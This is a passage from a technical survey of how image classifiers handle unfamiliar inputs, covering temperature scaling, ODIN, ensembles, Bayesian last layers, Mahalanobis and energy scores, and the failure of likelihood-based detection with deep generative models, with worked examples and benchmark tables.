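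This single number reduced the ECE of the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 0.055 to 0.019. A more flexible method, which fits a full matrix of weights to the logits, raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.255 because it had far too many parameters for the number of held-out examples. Temperature scaling does not change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property, and that a higher temperature always makes the predicted distribution more uncertain. They trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958.

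The finding that better networks are worse calibrated did not hold for long. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found several of the newest designs both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that a still later generation is underconfident. One of these models, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of ImageNet test images correctly but had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. Overconfidence on familiar inputs thus depends on how developers design and train a network, and they can largely correct it afterwards.

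### ODIN

In the same year, Liang and colleagues used temperature for detection. Their second author was Sharon Yixuan Li, whose doctoral adviser was the computer scientist John Hopcroft. Their method, ODIN, adds two changes to the softmax baseline and leaves the trained network as it is:

1. Divide the logits by a large temperature, often 1,000, before applying softmax.
2. Compute how the logarithm of the largest probability changes with each pixel, and shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it.
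3. Run the network on the shifted image, with the same temperature, and use the largest probability as the detection score.

The second step reverses a well-known attack that makes small changes to an image to lower the score of its correct class. ODIN raises the score of every image, but it tends to raise the scores of images from the training distribution more. For small ε, the logarithm of the score rises by about ε times the gradient's size (the sum of its absolute values over all pixels), and Liang and colleagues found that this size is usually larger for those images. For example, if two images both score 0.60, their gradients have sizes 200 and 50, and ε is 0.001, the scores rise to about 0.73 and 0.63. The classifier still labels the original image, so its accuracy is unaffected.

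They tested ODIN on two kinds of network, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, trained on the CIFAR data sets. Unfamiliar images came from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, as well as from collections of scenes and from random noise. These are some of the values of FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts:

| Network and training data | Unfamiliar images | Baseline | ODIN |
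|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 72.9% | 22.7% |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

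ODIN became famous for the result in the first row, but the last two rows, which share a network, are more informative. ODIN removed more than two thirds of the baseline's mistakes when the unfamiliar images came from another collection, but almost none when they came from the same collection and differed only in class. Much of ODIN's success may therefore have come from differences in how people had gathered and cropped the images.

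Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and ε separately for each unfamiliar data set, choosing the values that gave the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 images set aside from it. In deployment, nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar data the detector will meet. Liang and colleagues report that it seems to matter little which unfamiliar data set is used for tuning, which weakens this objection, but a designer still needs to have one.

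### Two uses of temperature

Temperature scaling and the first step of ODIN use the same formula for different purposes. For calibration, developers fit the temperature T so that confidence matches accuracy. In ODIN, they raise T until familiar and unfamiliar inputs separate, even if confidence no longer matches accuracy. Raising T affects detection because it changes how inputs rank by confidence, as a small example with three classes shows.

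| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | At T = 10 | At T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.3338 |
| 5, 4, −5 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.3346 |

For the first input, the confidence at temperature 1 is e² ÷ (e² + 1 + 1), or 0.79. At temperature 10 the logits become 0.2, 0 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.38. The first input ranks as more familiar than the second at temperature 1 but less familiar at temperature 10. The two inputs tie at a temperature of about 1.45.

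At low temperatures, confidence depends mainly on the closest competitor. The second input's runner-up is only 1 behind the top logit, and the third class, 10 behind, has little effect. At high temperatures, the exponential function is nearly a straight line over the range of the scaled logits, so confidence depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others. This gap is 2 for the first input and 5.5 for the second. Raising the temperature eventually stops making a difference, and Liang and colleagues saw little effect above 100.

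They explain that this helps because familiar classes resemble some classes and not others. When they ran a network on a photograph of a dog, the "dog" logit was only slightly above "cat" but far above "truck", as in the second input. An unfamiliar image produced one large logit and a cluster of similar ones, as in the first. At high temperature, the score depends little on the small gap between "dog" and "cat" and mostly on how far the largest logit is above the others as a whole. The networks they examined tended to behave this way, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

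With two classes, confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap/T)). This increases with the gap at every temperature T, so the input with the larger gap always ranks higher. Changing T therefore cannot affect the AUROC of the cat and dog classifier.

The temperature that suits detection makes calibration much worse. At T = 1,000, both inputs in the table have a confidence of about one third, so if the network is right 95% of the time, its ECE is about 0.62. For the underconfident models that Hekler and colleagues describe, calibration requires a temperature below 1, while detection works better with one above 1.

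### How the baselines fared later

ODIN's advantage shrank as researchers improved the tests. *CSI* (2020) found that the resized images released with ODIN contained artefacts from a faulty resizing procedure, which made them easy to detect from simple statistics of the pixels. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, excluded these sets from a benchmark of about 40 methods. They also tuned each method on unfamiliar classes that did not appear in the test. They report results separately for "near" unfamiliar images, which are hard to tell from the training data, and "far" ones, which are easier. The AUROC values are for standard residual networks:

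| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax baseline | Temperature scaling | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0% | 88.1% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7% | 91.0% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3% | 80.9% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8% | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | near | 76.0% | 77.1% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet | far | 85.2% | 87.6% | 89.5% |

ODIN beat the softmax baseline only on far images, and only for the two data sets with many classes. It was always worse on near images. Temperature scaling was always slightly better than the baseline, by 0.1 to 2.3 points. Newer methods improved much more on far images than on near ones. On ImageNet, a 2023 method called ASH reached 95.7% on far images but 78.2% on near ones, where it beat the baseline by about two points.

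Another simple alternative uses the largest logit without softmax. Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, which can indicate whether an input is familiar. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that earlier work found this score consistently better than softmax confidence in large-scale tests. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it scored 89.6% on far ImageNet images, about the same as ODIN but without ODIN's extra computation. On CIFAR-10, it scored slightly below the baseline for near images. The early methods are still used for comparison. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, tests its own detector against softmax confidence, temperature scaling and ODIN.

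### Why calibration does not give detection

The gains from temperature scaling are small because a classifier can be well calibrated without being good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and vice versa.

A classifier that always outputs the class frequencies, like the earlier one that was 50% confident about every photograph, is calibrated but gives an aeroplane the same score as a cat. ODIN's scores, by contrast, can rank inputs well while being useless as probabilities.

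Higher accuracy would not solve the problem, because calibration is an average over one distribution. Suppose two classifiers give identical, well-calibrated outputs on all photographs of cats and dogs. On aeroplanes, one always reports 99% confidence and will usually accept them, while the other always reports 50% and may detect them well. Every measurement that uses only cats and dogs, including ECE, is the same for both classifiers, so fitting a temperature on those photographs cannot distinguish them.

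A temperature fitted on one distribution may not suit another, even when the classes stay the same. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), temperature scaling cut the ECE of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.015 to 0.003 on clean images, but only from 0.148 to 0.107 on corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues found that it could also make calibration worse, raising the ECE of a model called EVA by 0.034 on the most severely corrupted ImageNet photographs.

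Among the models that Minderer and colleagues compared, those best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images were also the best calibrated on several altered versions, so calibration does carry over to some extent. But those tests kept the same classes, so a correct answer was always available. On a new class, a classifier's accuracy is zero, while its largest softmax probability is at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes it was trained on. A classifier of cats and dogs is therefore at least 50% confident about every aeroplane and cannot be calibrated on aeroplanes alone, whatever its softmax temperature.

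Experiments on detection support this argument. In *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024), temperature scaling improved calibration on medical records but raised the AUROC for detecting artificially altered records by at most one point. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) reports that a training penalty for miscalibration improved calibration on familiar data but did not help detection, while a separate training term that lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs helped detection a great deal.

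Better calibration does not guarantee better error prediction either, the other task for which Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax confidence. According to *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), several popular calibration methods lower confidence on correct answers so much that it overlaps more with confidence on errors, though the two goals do not have to conflict. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that detectors such as ODIN and the energy score, a later score that combines all the logits, also tend to predict errors worse than plain softmax confidence. The example with three classes suggests one reason. An input with logits of 5, 4 and −5 appears to belong to one of the first two classes, but it is uncertain which one. A high temperature makes it score as the more familiar of the two inputs, which hides the close runner-up that made an error likely.

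## Uncertainty estimates tested on unfamiliar data, 2016 to 2020

Softmax confidence comes from a single set of weights. Other weights might fit the training data just as well but give different answers on an unfamiliar input, and one network's output contains no information about them. Some researchers tried to estimate this uncertainty by averaging over many networks. Others built detection scores from information that softmax discards.

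### Disagreement as a warning

Suppose one network tells cats from dogs by the shape of their ears and another by the length of their snouts. Both label ordinary photographs correctly, because they were trained to. No training example determines how either network labels an aeroplane, so the two may well disagree. Disagreement among networks that all fit the training data should therefore indicate an input unlike that data.

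Bayesian neural networks express this idea in probabilities. The designer starts with a prior distribution over the weights. The training data turn it into a posterior distribution, which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction is then an average over the posterior:

P(label | input, data) = average of P(label | input, weights) over weights drawn from the posterior

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate the posterior. The Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, narrow in directions where a small change would make the fit much worse and wide in the others. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. It typically doubles the number of parameters, because each weight needs a spread as well as a mean.

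Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed a method that needs less computation. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step, which reduces overfitting. Developers normally switch it off after training. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times and averages the outputs. Each pass uses a different random part of the network, so the outputs vary, and their spread serves as an estimate of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions.

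To illustrate the method, they rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps and ran a LeNet 100 times on each of the 12 resulting images. The predicted class changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. On the two images classified as 5, the outputs varied widely between runs. A single high softmax value would have hidden this variation.

The Bayesian reading of dropout is open to doubt. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the training data, whereas developers often fix the dropout rate without consulting the data. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an average over many networks that share weights. If averaging does the work, one can also average separate networks, and they proposed a simple recipe for doing so:

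1. Train several networks, five by default, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order.
2. Give every network the whole training set. Random resampling, a common way to make the members of an ensemble differ, leaves each network with only about 63% of the distinct examples, and it made the results worse.
3. Average the networks' probabilities.

The recipe also includes optional training on slightly altered inputs. On ImageNet, the error rate was 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for an average of five and 18.7% for ten. To test the method on unfamiliar inputs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and showed them letters. The average prediction became much less certain as they added networks. Adding passes to Monte Carlo dropout had less effect, and it remained highly confident about some letters.

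### Splitting the uncertainty

An average prediction can be uncertain because every network is unsure or because the networks disagree. Entropy separates the two cases. The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes. It is 1 bit when two classes have equal probability and 0 when one class is certain. For any set of networks,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information.

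Researchers usually treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, since it remains even if the networks agree. They treat the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, since it is zero when all the networks give identical predictions. The table shows the split, in bits, for two networks that choose between cat and dog.

| First network | Second network | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
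|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction, 50% for each class, and therefore the same entropy, but they differ in mutual information. A photograph of both a cat and a dog should produce predictions like those in the first row, and an aeroplane should ideally produce predictions like those in the second. A detector based on mutual information would then accept the ambiguous photograph and flag the aeroplane. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement in almost the same way, as the sum of each network's divergence from the average prediction, which equals the mutual information times the number of networks.

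If the input in the last row is an aeroplane, both networks give "cat" a probability of 1, and both kinds of uncertainty come out as zero. The arithmetic is right, but mutual information can reveal that an input is unfamiliar only if the networks' predictions for it differ. Networks with the same design and training data may have learned the same features. They will then all label an aeroplane as a cat if it has the features they use to identify cats, and adding more networks of the same kind doesn't help.

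This happened in the test with letters, where the digit networks agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that don't resemble any digit. Their agreement is understandable, since the pixels alone may not show whether a vertical stroke is a digit, but the letter still comes from a class absent in training. *Trust Issues* (2020) reported another negative result, concluding that uncertainty estimates do not make OOD detection reliable on tables of patient data.

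### Calibration under increasing corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of these methods on shifted data. They trained image classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, then tested them on versions with 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five levels of intensity. Corruption does not change the correct labels, so this is covariate shift, and they could still measure accuracy and calibration.

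The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10. The first, second and third columns of numbers show the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile across the corrupted test sets.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
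| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as corruption increased. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the ensemble at the lower quartile but a much higher ECE at the upper quartile. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that better calibration on in-distribution data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Calibration carried over better in the newer image models that Minderer and colleagues compared in 2021, so the problem depends partly on the type of network.

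On ImageNet, the ensemble had an upper quartile of 0.053, compared with 0.109 for dropout, 0.129 for temperature scaling and 0.164 for a single network. One likely reason is that an ensemble can adjust its confidence for each input, whereas a fitted temperature applies the same correction to all of them. If five networks are each 95% confident but three choose "cat" and two choose "dog", the average confidence in "cat" is only 59%. Size alone did not explain the ensemble's advantage, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a much larger ensemble.

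The advantage did not extend to every kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues also trained models to predict clicks on advertisements, and simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the categories in the input. The median ECE was 0.097 for a single network, 0.100 for an ensemble and 0.113 after temperature scaling, so temperature scaling made calibration worse than no correction. Variational inference did best on MNIST's small images of digits under strong shift, but it was hard to get working on larger problems, so the MNIST results were a poor guide to results on other data.

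The comparison also tested classifiers on classes that were not in their training data. Most of the MNIST classifiers were highly confident about letters. On photographs of house numbers, the predictions of CIFAR-10 classifiers had higher entropy with temperature scaling than with any other method, including ensembles. But when temperature scaling corrects overconfidence, it also raises the entropy of predictions on familiar images, so this result does not make it the best detector. In a more realistic test, the classifiers had to identify 10 classes of bacteria from DNA sequences mixed with sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles did best, but even their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

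### Certainty far from the data

Corrupted photographs still resemble the training images, but the theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns inputs far from the training data. As an input moves away in almost any direction, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100%. The proof relies on the network being linear within each of finitely many regions. These regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one cannot return to it. An input that keeps moving outward in a straight line must therefore eventually enter a region it never leaves. There, the gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others grows without limit, unless two classes tie for the fastest rise.

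For example, if the logits at distance a are 2a and a, the confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a)), which is 99.995% at a = 10.

The theorem also limits what ensembles can do. Far from the data, each ReLU network assigns nearly all its probability to one class, so averaging the networks' probabilities is nearly the same as counting how many networks predict each class. If three of five networks predict "cat" and two predict "dog", the average confidence in "cat" is about 60%. If all five predict "cat", it is close to 100%, and the mutual information is close to zero.

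Hein and colleagues also tested whether the effect persists when pixel values are limited, as they are in real images. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

As a remedy, they trained networks to give low confidence on noise. For each noise image, they also searched for the nearby image on which the network was most confident, and penalised that confidence. The average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. The AUROC for detecting house numbers, which look quite unlike the training images, rose from 85.0% to 98.1%. But for images from CIFAR-100, which are the same kind of photograph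 with different classes, it barely changed, going from 85.6% to 85.2%.

The theorem still applies to the retrained networks, since they are also ReLU networks, but they reach high confidence further away, with a median factor of 45 for CIFAR-10. Changing the behaviour in the limit requires changing how the network computes its probabilities.

### A partly Bayesian remedy

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) addressed overconfidence by treating a network's weights as uncertain. Their proof covers classification with two classes and any Gaussian distribution over the weights, even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain.

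The example with logits 2a and a shows how it works. The gap between them is a. Suppose that the gap is really w × a, where the weight w has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s. At distance a, the gap then has a mean of a and a standard deviation of sa, so its uncertainty grows as fast as the gap itself. A standard approximation to the average probability replaces the gap with

z = a ÷ √(1 + (π/8) s²a²),

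and the confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). For large a, the 1 under the root hardly matters and z approaches 1.6/s. With s = 1, the confidence is 70% at a = 1 and 83% at a = 10, and it never exceeds about 83%.

Limiting confidence does not guarantee detection. In the example, confidence still rises with distance, so the input at 10 scores as more familiar than the input at 1. The limit also depends on how uncertain the weights are. With s = 0.2, it is 99.97%. A larger s lowers the limit, but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

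Kristiadi and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer of trained networks. It needs no retraining and, with two classes, leaves the predicted labels unchanged. They also tested it with more than two classes, where they had no proof. The unfamiliar inputs included noise images multiplied by 100 or 2,000, and LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes. These are some of the AUROC values:

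| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | noise × 100 | 11.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | noise × 2,000 | 10.9% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | noise × 2,000 | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 78.8% | 80.4% |

An AUROC far below 50% means the network is usually more confident about noise than about real images. The Bayesian last layer reversed this for CIFAR-10 but not for MNIST, where the network was still 99.9% confident about the noise. Making all the layers Bayesian raised the AUROC on MNIST to 97.3%. On the real photographs in the table, the last-layer method gained only 0.6 to 1.6 points.

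Even the good results on noise warrant some caution, because Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images to choose how uncertain the weights should be. Ovadia and colleagues had found that their last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference did worse than an ordinary network on shifted images and house numbers. Being slightly Bayesian can remove false certainty on inputs extremely far from the training data, but detection is mostly difficult for inputs closer to it.

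### Mahalanobis distance

Chow's rule also led to overconfidence about extreme inputs, and the older remedy was to reject inputs far from the training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied this remedy to the internal representation of a trained network.

Let f(x) be the list of features that the network computes just before its last layer. Lee and colleagues calculate the average features μ of each class over the training examples, and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around these averages. The detection score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

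M(x) = max over classes of −(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation by how much the feature normally varies. If two independent features have variances of 4 and 1, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance for the first feature and 4 for the second. In the earlier example with one measurement, where cats average −1 and dogs +1 with a variance of 1, an input at 2 scores −1 and an input at 10 scores −81, although softmax would give "dog" a higher probability at 10 than at 2.

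Lee and colleagues justify the Mahalanobis score by linking it to softmax. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have the form of a softmax. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class indicates how high that class's density is, information that softmax loses because it keeps only the ratios between class densities.

The full method adds two steps to the distance score. One shifts the pixels slightly to raise the score, as in ODIN. The other combines scores from several layers of the network, with weights fitted to examples. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the share of unfamiliar images accepted (FPR95) was 67.5% with softmax confidence, 13.5% with ODIN, 45.5% with the distance alone, and 3.6% with the full method. The extra steps therefore accounted for much of the improvement over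 softmax confidence and all of the improvement over ODIN.

The extra steps need tuning, and Lee and colleagues first tuned them on 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar collection used in the test. They then repeated the experiment using deliberately altered training images instead. In the worst case, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the FPR95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1%, which shows how much a good result can depend on knowing the unfamiliar data in advance. The increase was smaller on most other pairs of data sets, and the method still beat ODIN tuned in the same way.

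### The energy score

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it. Their energy function combines all the logits:

E(x) = −T × log Σ e^(logit/T)

The sum runs over the classes, log is the natural logarithm, and the temperature T is usually 1. Low energy indicates a familiar input, so −E(x) serves as the detection score. Logits of 4 and 1 give the same softmax confidence as logits of −6 and −9, but their detection scores are 4.05 and −5.95. Liu and colleagues found a similar case among real images, in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 but scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

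The two scores are closely related. At T = 1,

log(softmax confidence) = largest logit − energy score.

Familiar images tend to have both a larger top logit and a higher energy score, so subtracting one from the other removes part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over six collections of unfamiliar images was 51.0% for softmax confidence, 35.7% for ODIN, 37.1% for the Mahalanobis score and 33.0% for the energy score. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 80.4%, 74.6%, 54.0% and 73.6%. Unlike ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, the energy score needs no tuning. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average AUROC only slightly over softmax confidence, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and lowered it on house numbers and textures.

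Detection improved much more when Liu and colleagues also retrained the network to give high energy to a large set of miscellaneous images from the web. The average FPR95 fell to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and 47.6% on CIFAR-100. This approach requires unfamiliar images during training, though they don't have to come from the collections used in the test.

Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score is "theoretically aligned" with the probability density of the input. The score equals the logarithm of a density plus a constant, but only because they define that density as proportional to e^(−E(x)). Ordinary training does not make the defined density match the real one. Adding 10 to every logit for an input raises its energy score by 10 but leaves its softmax probabilities and training loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not directly determine the level of the logits, though in practice that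 level is often higher for familiar images.

The energy score does not fix the problem far from the data either. With logits of 2a and a, the score is approximately 2a, so it rises without limit as the input moves away. The Mahalanobis score, however, falls as long as the features move further from the class averages.

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) described another weakness. The last layer of a network turns a long list of features into a short list of logits. With 512 features and 10 classes, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting the logits. Two images can therefore have very different features but identical energy. Isaac-Medina and colleagues reduced the number of features and trained the last layer to respond more strongly to changes in them. Applied to a version of the energy method trained with artificial outliers, these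 changes cut the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 33.7% to 28.2%.

Any score computed only from the logits, including softmax confidence, misses the same changes. The Mahalanobis score can detect them because it uses the features directly. However, no score computed from the features can detect a difference that the features don't represent.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 questioned whether epistemic uncertainty is well enough defined to serve as a warning. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, report that no definition of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is universally accepted. One difficulty is that the boundary between the two depends on the set-up, as *JUCAL* (2026) and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*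 (2025) point out.

Young proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. The first equates it with mutual information, and the second with the part of the uncertainty that disappears as training data accumulate. In a noiseless version of Young's counterexample, a hidden bit determines the label of every type 1 input, and training includes no type 1 inputs. Models that fit the data are evenly divided between the two labels, as in the table row with predictions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mutual information is 1 bit and the average entropy is 0, so all the uncertainty is epistemic under the first definition. None of it is epistemic under the second, because more training data never reduce it.

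Mutual information is more useful for detection here because it flags an input about which the training data provide no information. But it does so only because some models in the set predict one label and some predict the other. If every model predicted the same label, the mutual information would be zero, even though the data would still provide no information about the input.

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also hard to tell apart in practice. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites two works from 2024 that question whether they can be cleanly separated in high-capacity models. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes "epistemic collapse", in which the measured epistemic uncertainty vanishes as networks grow. Total uncertainty then increasingly tracks aleatoric uncertainty, which leaves little for a detector based on disagreement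 to measure. A larger network may therefore be more accurate but worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs.

Others think better design can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty with parameters trained to predict avoidable errors, and aleatoric uncertainty with separate parameters trained to predict ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates without hurting predictive performance. The epistemic estimate responded more to prediction errors and the amount of data, while the aleatoric estimate followed ambiguity, such as disagreement among human annotators.

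Wizgall and colleagues released 13 partly synthetic data sets that can be used to test such claims. The correct posterior is known for these data sets, so researchers can compare each estimate with a true value instead of checking only whether the two estimates differ. Success on such tests would show that a method measures the intended quantity, but whether that quantity is the right one for detection is disputed. Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that measuring uncertainty about the label is not the same as measuring whether an input is unfamiliar.

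## Density models and their failure, 2018 to 2021

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed flagging inputs with low probability density, which is an alternative to measuring distances between features. He worked with inputs much simpler than photographs, but by 2018 several kinds of neural network could estimate a density for photographs too.

These networks are known as deep generative models, because they can also produce new images. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates images from a short hidden code and gives an approximate density. A normalising flow, such as Glow, reversibly transforms an image x into a list z of equally many numbers, which it treats as draws from a standard Gaussian. Its density for the image is

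log p(x) = log p(z) + log(stretch),

where the stretch is the factor by which the transformation expands volume around x. The literature calls the density that a model assigns to an input its likelihood.

### House numbers and photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether likelihood can be used to detect unfamiliar images. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and computed likelihoods for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They also trained it on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and tested it on MNIST digits. They report results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

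| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | unseen CIFAR-10 images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | unseen FashionMNIST images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | digits | 1.833 |

In both cases the unfamiliar images had higher likelihoods than the familiar ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model's density for an average house number was therefore about 2^3,300 times its density for an average CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole distribution of likelihoods was shifted, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. A detector that flags low densities would accept nearly all the house numbers.

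PixelCNN and a VAE behaved the same way, as did Glow when trained on ImageNet or on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and tested on house numbers. Averaging five Glow models left the gap almost unchanged, although averaging had helped classifiers. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

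Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixel values have a similar average but vary less. For example, suppose that every value in the training images follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model has learned this exactly. The average log-density of a value with mean 0 and variance v is then a constant minus v/2. Unfamiliar images with a variance of 0.5 therefore score 0.25 higher per value than training images, or 768 higher over an image's 3,072 values. Moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, as this explanation predicts. The mathematical version of the argument relies on a rough approximation and covers only a restricted kind of flow, whose stretch is the same for every image.

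Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general form of the explanation. For any collection of images,

average log-likelihood = −(divergence of the collection from the model) − (entropy of the collection).

A detector should respond to the divergence, which measures how badly the model describes the collection. But a collection of simple, similar images has low entropy, which can raise its average log-likelihood more than a large divergence lowers it. In the Gaussian example, halving the variance increases the divergence by 0.10 per value and reduces the entropy by 0.35, which gives the same net gain of 0.25 in average log-likelihood.

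### Typical sets

The densest region of a distribution may contain almost none of its samples. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density at distance r from the centre is e^(−r²/2) times the density at the centre. Nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, so the centre is about e^1,536 times as dense as the region where samples fall. Samples still almost never land near the centre, because the volume there is so small. If the centre represents a flat grey image, that image is the most likely one, yet the model will almost never generate it. Similarly, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never produced anything that looked like a house number.

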